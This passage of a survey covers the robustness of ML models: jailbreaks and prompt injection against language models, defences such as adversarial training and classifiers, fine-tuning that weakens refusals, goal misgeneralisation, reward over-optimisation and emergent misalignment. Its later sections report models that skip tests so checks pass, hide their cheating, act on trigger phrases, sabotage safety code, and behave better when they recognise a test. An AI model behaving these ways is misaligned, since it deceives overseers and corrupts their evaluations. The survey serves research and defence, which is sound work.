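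Training the last layer first hardly helped here. These models already had a last layer trained on ImageNet, so the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described was probably not the main cause. Small fine-tuning sets contributed to the problem, because CLIP lost more accuracy when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned it on fewer ImageNet images per class. Fine-tuning on photographs of cars also harmed more than robustness, reducing the accuracy of a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B from 66.6% to 6.8% on ImageNet itself.

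The optimiser settings mattered even more. Switching to the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001 cut the LAION-2B model's drop from 38.1 points to 4.8. The two web-trained models still ranked last in that setting, but the ranking apparently reflects the size of the drop, since losing 4.8 points would leave the LAION-2B model at about 57%, far above where the ImageNet-only model started. The experiments show that a model pretrained on more data can be easier to damage, but they are a weak reason to start from one pretrained on less data, because a developer who fine-tunes gently, or trains only the last layer, can keep most of the advantage.

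### Whether adversarial robustness survives

Web pretraining gave CLIP little adversarial robustness for fine-tuning to remove, but the right kind of fine-tuning can add robustness that carries over to new tasks. In 2022 Chengzhi Mao and colleagues showed that imperceptible perturbations greatly reduce CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images, which raised its accuracy under attack by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

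Whether an adversarially trained network stays robust after fine-tuning depends on what happens to its features. Ali Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that a new last layer on top of a robust network's frozen features inherits much of its robustness. Retraining all the layers on unaltered images tends to remove it, because the loss again rewards any feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones. Shafahi's team preserved much of the robustness by adding a penalty that kept the new features close to the old ones. Continuing to attack the images during fine-tuning also works. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 54.9%, compared with 44.0% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

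## Attacks on language models and the durability of safety training

Fine-tuning can remove robustness that an image model gained in pretraining. It is also where language models learn to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's instructions. In both cases, a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs fails on inputs that someone chose to make it fail.

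### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Pretraining on web text teaches the model to continue a text plausibly, whether or not the result is harmful. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In a further stage, the model writes replies, a scoring system r rates them, and training looks for parameters that maximise

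$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p,\,p_{\text{before}}\big)$$

The second term keeps the model close to what it was before this stage. Refusal is a learned pattern stored in the same parameters as everything else, not a separate rule against harmful replies, so it might not extend to requests unlike those in the safety training.

### How text differs from pixels

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) compares these attacks with adversarial images and finds the newer problems harder in almost every respect.

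Automated attacks are harder on language models than on image classifiers because text is discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but there is nothing halfway between two words, so gradients are a poor guide to which word to try next. The number of possible inputs does not explain the difference, since it is vast for images too. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches over text as close to random search, and human experts still find the strongest attacks. The failure of an automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of PGD on an image classifier.

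Attacks on language models also have no natural limit on how much the input can change. Instructions for making a weapon are an unwanted output whatever the prompt, so an attacker can write anything. In image classification, the correct label depends on the picture, so researchers limit the perturbation to exclude changes that alter the correct label, such as turning a cat into a dog.

There is no exact definition of a harmful reply. Most researchers use another language model to judge replies, but such judges are less reliable than people, and attacks can fool them too. A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. In the extreme case, a developer could block every reply that the judge labels harmful, and the defence would then get a perfect score from the same judge. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so tests have to measure usefulness as well.

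Prompt injections are easier to score, because a tester can check whether the model took a particular unauthorised action. But the planted instruction may be harmless in itself and wrong only because it did not come from the user, which makes injections harder to recognise.

Language model defences, like those for image classifiers, need to be tested against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested published defences and overcame twelve, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

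### Training on known attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, with text in place of pixels. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini. The researchers wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools and sees private data, then ran automated attacks to find planted texts that made it leak the data. They paired each successful attack with a reply that carries out the user's task and ignores the planted text, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs.

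The average success rate of three attacks, each adapted to the model under test, fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5 across two scenarios. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in a scenario with an email tool that also appeared in the training data, but only from 100% to 94.6% in a scenario with a calendar tool that did not. The two models differ in more than this training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

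On 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only on this fixed set. They also tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each. In 16 of the 24 combinations, adapting the attack to the defence worked at least as well as reusing an attack made for the undefended model. It did worse in the other eight, and they suspect that something like gradient masking is the cause.

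One of the eight defences reminds the model, after it has read the untrusted material, not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, this held the strongest attack to a success rate of 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The reminder evidently accounted for most of the protection there. But it suits a narrow test better than a real assistant, because users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private information.

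Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability, in contrast to results with image classifiers. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. A comparison with the same model trained without the attacks would have been more convincing.

### Perturbing activations instead of words

Training on known attacks says little about unknown ones. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the problem by perturbing the model's internal activations. If h(x) stands for the activations at some inner layer and g for the rest of the network, the developer solves

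$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where y is the desired reply, such as a refusal. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them, and one perturbation may stand in for many different texts that would have a similar effect inside the network. In 2024 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported that a version of this method resisted jailbreaks better than adversarial training on text, with orders of magnitude less computation.

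The weak point is the choice of ε. Some perturbations within the budget correspond to no possible text, so training against them may waste effort or make the model less useful. Training may also miss harmful texts that move the activations further than ε. Later in 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues had human experts attack several defended models, including one with latent adversarial training. The experts succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were in the single digits.

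### Separate classifiers

A developer can also block harmful exchanges with a separate model, without changing the original. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic listed allowed and forbidden kinds of content and used its model Claude to generate many example prompts and replies of each kind. It then varied the examples' language and style and trained the classifiers on them, along with harmless requests meant to limit false alarms.

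On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased computation by 23.7%. In a public test, 339 people got past at least the first of eight forbidden questions, and together they spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test. No one obtained answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh. One of them used what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most questions in a field.

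Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with its prompt, since a reply can look harmless on its own. They then cut the cost by screening all traffic with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already produced:

$$z_t=w\cdot a_t+b$$

Here a_t denotes the activations at token t, and a high score means harm is probable. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

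The probe's training labels cover whole exchanges, but it must score a reply while the model is still writing it. If two exchanges start identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position in proportion to the exponential of that average. This gives very little weight to positions that look harmless and heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

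In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted sum of their scores. The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to the first row | Production traffic refused |
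|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last system uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself. The refusal rates include justified refusals, so false refusals are rarer than these rates suggest. False refusals may affect scientific requests more than others, since the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

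The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in cost. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside it found some for the third, using automated tools and substantial effort.

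These classifiers screen only for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Secrecy also helps protect them. Carlini and Wagner broke detectors that read a network's inner layers, but they did it by computing gradients through the detectors, which a customer of an online service can't do.

### Whether any of this is progress

Rando and colleagues warned in 2025 that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. They gave the 2026 ICML version a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and wrote in its abstract that the work "may be failing" already.

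Developers can reply that attackers now have to work much harder. Claude without the new classifiers let through 86% of synthetic jailbreaks in one 2025 test, and a year later 1,736 hours of paid attempts produced no universal jailbreak. Getting past a safeguard can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that evaded the older classifiers and to 49% under another.

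Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they distinguish this from worst-case security. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) illustrates the difference. On one benchmark, a single prompt injection succeeded about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Rando and colleagues also object that outsiders can't reproduce results on systems whose developers keep changing them without notice.

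The claim of "no progress" seems too strong if the aim is to make misuse slow and expensive, and the classifier results are reasonable evidence that developers can do that for a narrow subject. The claim is fair as a statement about guarantees, because none of these defences comes with anything like a certified radius. A rare successful attack also matters more as the information becomes more dangerous.

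### Larger models and longer reasoning

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are more robust even without special defences. They used models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam, where success is easy to define. Increasing size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

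Adversarial training reduced attack success to below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness but more computation overall, because each example takes more computation to process. They were also more robust when the attack text appeared in a somewhat different position than in training. No model was reliably robust when the position changed a lot.

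Howe and colleagues then asked whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more computation. They plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation doubles what the attacker needs, while a slope of 0.5 would mean that the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much. The slope was below 1 for every model, so the attacker had the advantage. Larger models started from a better position, however, and if that trend continued, attacks would eventually require more computation than defence. The models in the study are far smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody has shown that the trend extends to models of that size.

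Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's deployed models. Gemini's robustness did not improve as much as its abilities, and models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the planted instructions better.

Using more computation on each reply looks more promising. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks. In many tests with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text in the prompt, the attack success rate approached zero as the models reasoned longer. In a few tests it rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

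Longer reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. In those cases, attackers found wordings for which a reply was not clearly a violation, and more reasoning does not settle what a rule means. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a safe reply: separating instructions from data, having rules that cover the case, knowing those rules, and applying them to unfamiliar inputs. They claim that reasoning helps only with the last requirement.

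Extra reasoning also helped little with adversarial images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that in the OpenAI experiments, the success rate of image attacks fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning shown. They suggest that reasoning can't undo an attack that has already corrupted what the model perceives. To test this, they took three models that accept images and had received different amounts of adversarial training, and added an instruction to disregard the attacker's text in the picture. Under PGD attacks, the instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, made little difference to the second and did not help the third. The test had only two runs per condition, but it suggests that extra reasoning adds to adversarial training and can't replace it.

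### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Classifiers protect a model only where its developer runs them. People who download a model can run it without the classifiers, and many companies fine-tune models, which changes the parameters that produce refusals.

Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens even when nobody intends it. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and sent them harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose from about 6% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1% to 16% for Meta's Llama 2. Gentler training settings weakened the safety training less, just as they did less damage with CLIP.

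Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, partly because the loss contains no term that preserves them and partly because every answer in such a dataset starts by doing what the user asked. Suppose that, on a harmful request, a model's score for opening with a refusal exceeds its score for opening with compliance by 4, which gives a refusal probability of 98%. If fine-tuning shifts the model toward compliance on requests in general and reduces that lead to 1, the probability falls to 73%, even though no training example mentioned anything harmful.

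The opening of a reply matters so much because safety training seems to change little else. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared models' token predictions on harmful replies before and after safety training. They found large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that. They also tested a version of Llama 2 without safety training, which answered about 69% of harmful requests. When they started its replies with a few words of refusal, the share of harmful replies fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could produce good scores just by teaching it to begin one. This is good evidence that the change is concentrated at the start, at least in the models of that period, but it doesn't show that every failure to refuse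 has this cause.

### How well the remedies have held

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduced the damage but did not restore the original level of safety.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" (2024) proposed a fine-tuning loss that penalises changes to the model's predictions more heavily for the first few tokens of a response than for later ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama 2 complied with about 23% of harmful requests. With the new loss it complied with about 3%, and its summaries were almost as good. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company chooses the loss, but it offers no protection once someone else has the parameters and can choose a different one.

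Researchers have tried to build models that resist deliberate retraining. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker here is strictly stronger than in work on adversarial examples, because the attacker can alter the model as well as the input. Testing is also harder, because an evaluator has to search over parameters, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the input values, and try many training settings, any of which might defeat the safeguards. In late 2024, Qi and colleagues retested two prominent methods and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up undid much of the reported protection.

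Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has been more durable so far. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods applied after pretraining, and the filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, and a developer has to decide what to filter before training begins.

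## Learned goals and rewards outside their training conditions

When a classifier fails under distribution shift, it gives a wrong label. A system that acts can fail in a worse way, by keeping its skills in the new conditions but using them for something its developer did not intend.

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a game-playing program, takes actions and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail under distribution shift. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it acts capably but earns little reward, because its behaviour fits a different reward from the one used in training.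 "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent represents an aim internally.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

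An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident in many levels. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different scoring method. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.5% for a policy that only moved and jumped to the right at random. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid obstacles. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

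Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

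The coin's position is a spurious feature, like the grass in photographs of cows. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward alone can't determine which one the agent learns. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so its training didn't determine whether it should pursue the color or the shape. When they made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

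An agent can also learn more than one such rule. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's predictions were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic rated the position in front of the wall more highly. Anyone using the critic to predict what the agent would do would therefore have been wrong.

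### Training on the levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how to choose training levels so that pursuing the wrong goal no longer gives a high return. Suppose the cheese is in the usual corner in 99% of mazes, and the highest possible return in any maze is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best may produce this agent.

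Their alternative has an adversary choose the mazes with the highest regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's own:

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\left[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. The adversary would pick the 1% of mazes in which the cheese has moved, where the corner-seeking agent can lose up to 1 unit of return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return under any shift among the available levels.

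Choosing the levels with the lowest return would work less well than choosing those with the highest regret. Suppose the agent earns 0.2 in a maze where the maximum is 0.2, and 0.3 in a maze where the maximum is 1. An adversary that minimizes return picks the first maze, where the agent has nothing left to learn, while one that maximizes regret picks the second.

In experiments on small grid worlds, regret-based training led to less goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly drawn levels, but did not always prevent it. The method also requires levels in which the intended goal differs from the proxy goal, and a correct reward in those levels.

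An agent could instead ask a supervisor for help when a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues found that this consistently improved performance in CoinRun, but with methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. One would expect this if the internal state does not represent the coin, because moving the coin would then change nothing that these methods can measure.

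### Reward models and over-optimisation

The scoring system that rates a language model's replies during training is usually a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgements. Developers train its scores r on pairs of replies that people have compared, so that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Scores of 3 and 1, for example, mean an 88% chance that people prefer the first reply.

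As the language model learns to write replies with higher scores, its replies become less like the ones people compared to train the reward model. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality of the replies levels off or falls. Training for high scores exploits the reward model's errors much as an adversarial attack exploits a classifier's, even though nobody intends harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people for millions of judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its outputs.

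They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score R followed a different curve in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model, so it measures how much optimisation has changed the replies. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A higher α means a faster gain at first, and a higher β means an earlier decline.

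For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The gold score there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 replies. Choosing among 16 gives a gold score of 0.90, and choosing among 60,000 gives 0.66. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, where the gold score is about 1.36. Beyond d ≈ 7.4, the optimised model scores lower than the original.

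Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution, so on their reading larger reward models are more robust. Penalizing the KL divergence did no better than stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

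Collecting new comparisons during training should help, because the reward model learns about the replies the language model now writes. If α and β stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance, the highest reachable gold score is k times as large as with one round. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

Later work extends these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance grows roughly as

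$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Once K exceeds log M, up to constants, moving further from the original model brings no more gain. Doubling this limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The problem also occurs when automatic checks replace a learned reward. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to end programs early or skip tests so that the checks would pass. Penalising the model for writing about such plans in its reasoning made it stop mentioning them, but it kept cheating.

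### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go avoids the difficulty of a faulty reward, because the rules determine exactly who has won. The best Go programs have been far stronger than people for years. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest public program, in more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group by surrounding it. KataGo does not detect the danger in time.

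Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker learned to beat the program. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods.

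The first two defences worked well against the attackers used in training. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the new attackers' win rates and the number of visits, or search steps, the program made before each move.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
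| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. Its 4% win rate at 4,096 visits reflects a weak attacker more than a program that is robust when it searches deeply, since the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at sixteen times as many visits. The defences did make attacks harder, since the undefended KataGo had lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits.

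Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. People see little difference between them and can easily counter them all, but the programs had evidently learned to recognise particular shapes instead of the general danger.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

A model can also generalise further than its developer intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original model almost never gave such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

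The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. The model had therefore learned from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from the code. The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and fine-tuning partly taught the model the broader rule. In another version, Betley and colleagues included flawed code in the training answers only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

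*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a jailbreak because the model may still refuse directly harmful requests. The paper also describes work that produced the effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. It was enough to train a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

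The effect is uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions on training and test prompts, which supports the idea that it strengthens a general tendency already present in the model. Changing the training schedule did not clearly produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

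Learning to cheat on a reward can have the same effect. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Later safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations but not in all tasks that involved taking actions. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehavior, much as mentioning a security class had done in the experiments by Betley and colleagues.

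### Models that recognise a test

Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied whether training against scheming carries over to new situations. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. They taught the models o3 and o4-mini rules against deception and trained them to reason about these rules before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

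This is a larger transfer than most methods for distribution shift have achieved, but the models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the tests. After the training, their written reasoning more often mentioned that they were being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to include more of these remarks, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they altered it to include fewer, the models took more. Recognition therefore explains part of the improvement, though nobody knows how much.

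Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 2%, a fifth of the rate in use. More tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. "Looks like a test" is a spurious feature here, because it correlates with good behaviour during evaluation and is mostly absent in use.

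Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked leading models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The experiments that altered the models' reasoning are better evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because a model could identify a test without behaving differently.

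### Whether robustness research helps with alignment

Alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue the intended goals, can learn a lot from work on robustness. Goal misgeneralisation and shortcut learning both arise when training data fit more than one rule, and more varied data helps with both. Regret-based training extends adversarial training from pixels to whole situations. Over-optimisation follows predictable curves. In Go, attackers trained against a finished defence found weaknesses that older attackers had missed.

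The main objection is that robustness research usually starts with a known right answer, such as the label of a photograph. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume a correct reward in the levels where the goals differ, which are the cases a developer is least likely to have considered. Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's score as the truth, but point out that people's judgements can also be wrong. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A reward model that reproduced those judgements with perfect robustness would still have rewarded this behaviour.

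Robustness can make a wrong goal more harmful. If a CoinRun agent has learned to head for the wrong place, it will get there more often when it avoids obstacles more reliably in new levels.

The missing definition is only part of the problem, since Tseng and colleagues' defences failed in Go, a game with exact rules. The researchers still had to define a robust player, because any player can lose to a better one. Among other things, they required that the program not lose through blunders a person would avoid, and that training an attacker take a lot of compute. Neither requirement depends on a perturbation budget, and both could apply to other systems.

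People can also sometimes supply the missing definition with little effort. Armstrong and colleagues used a method that derives two possible goals for the CoinRun agent from unlabelled test levels, and a person then chose between pictures of them. After further training in those levels on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% before. The method is proprietary, and the result comes from the company that developed it. The method also relies on a person recognising which picture shows the intended outcome, which is easy with a coin but much harder with a long research report or a large program.

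The testing methods seem to transfer better than the defences. An evaluator can attack a reward model or a safety-trained model adaptively without a complete theory of what people want, because many failures are obvious once someone finds them. This advantage is weaker when a model can recognise that it is being tested. An image classifier gives the same output for the same pixels in testing and in use, but a language model may behave differently if the surrounding text suggests a test. Evaluators therefore need difficult tests that the model can't easily distinguish from real use.
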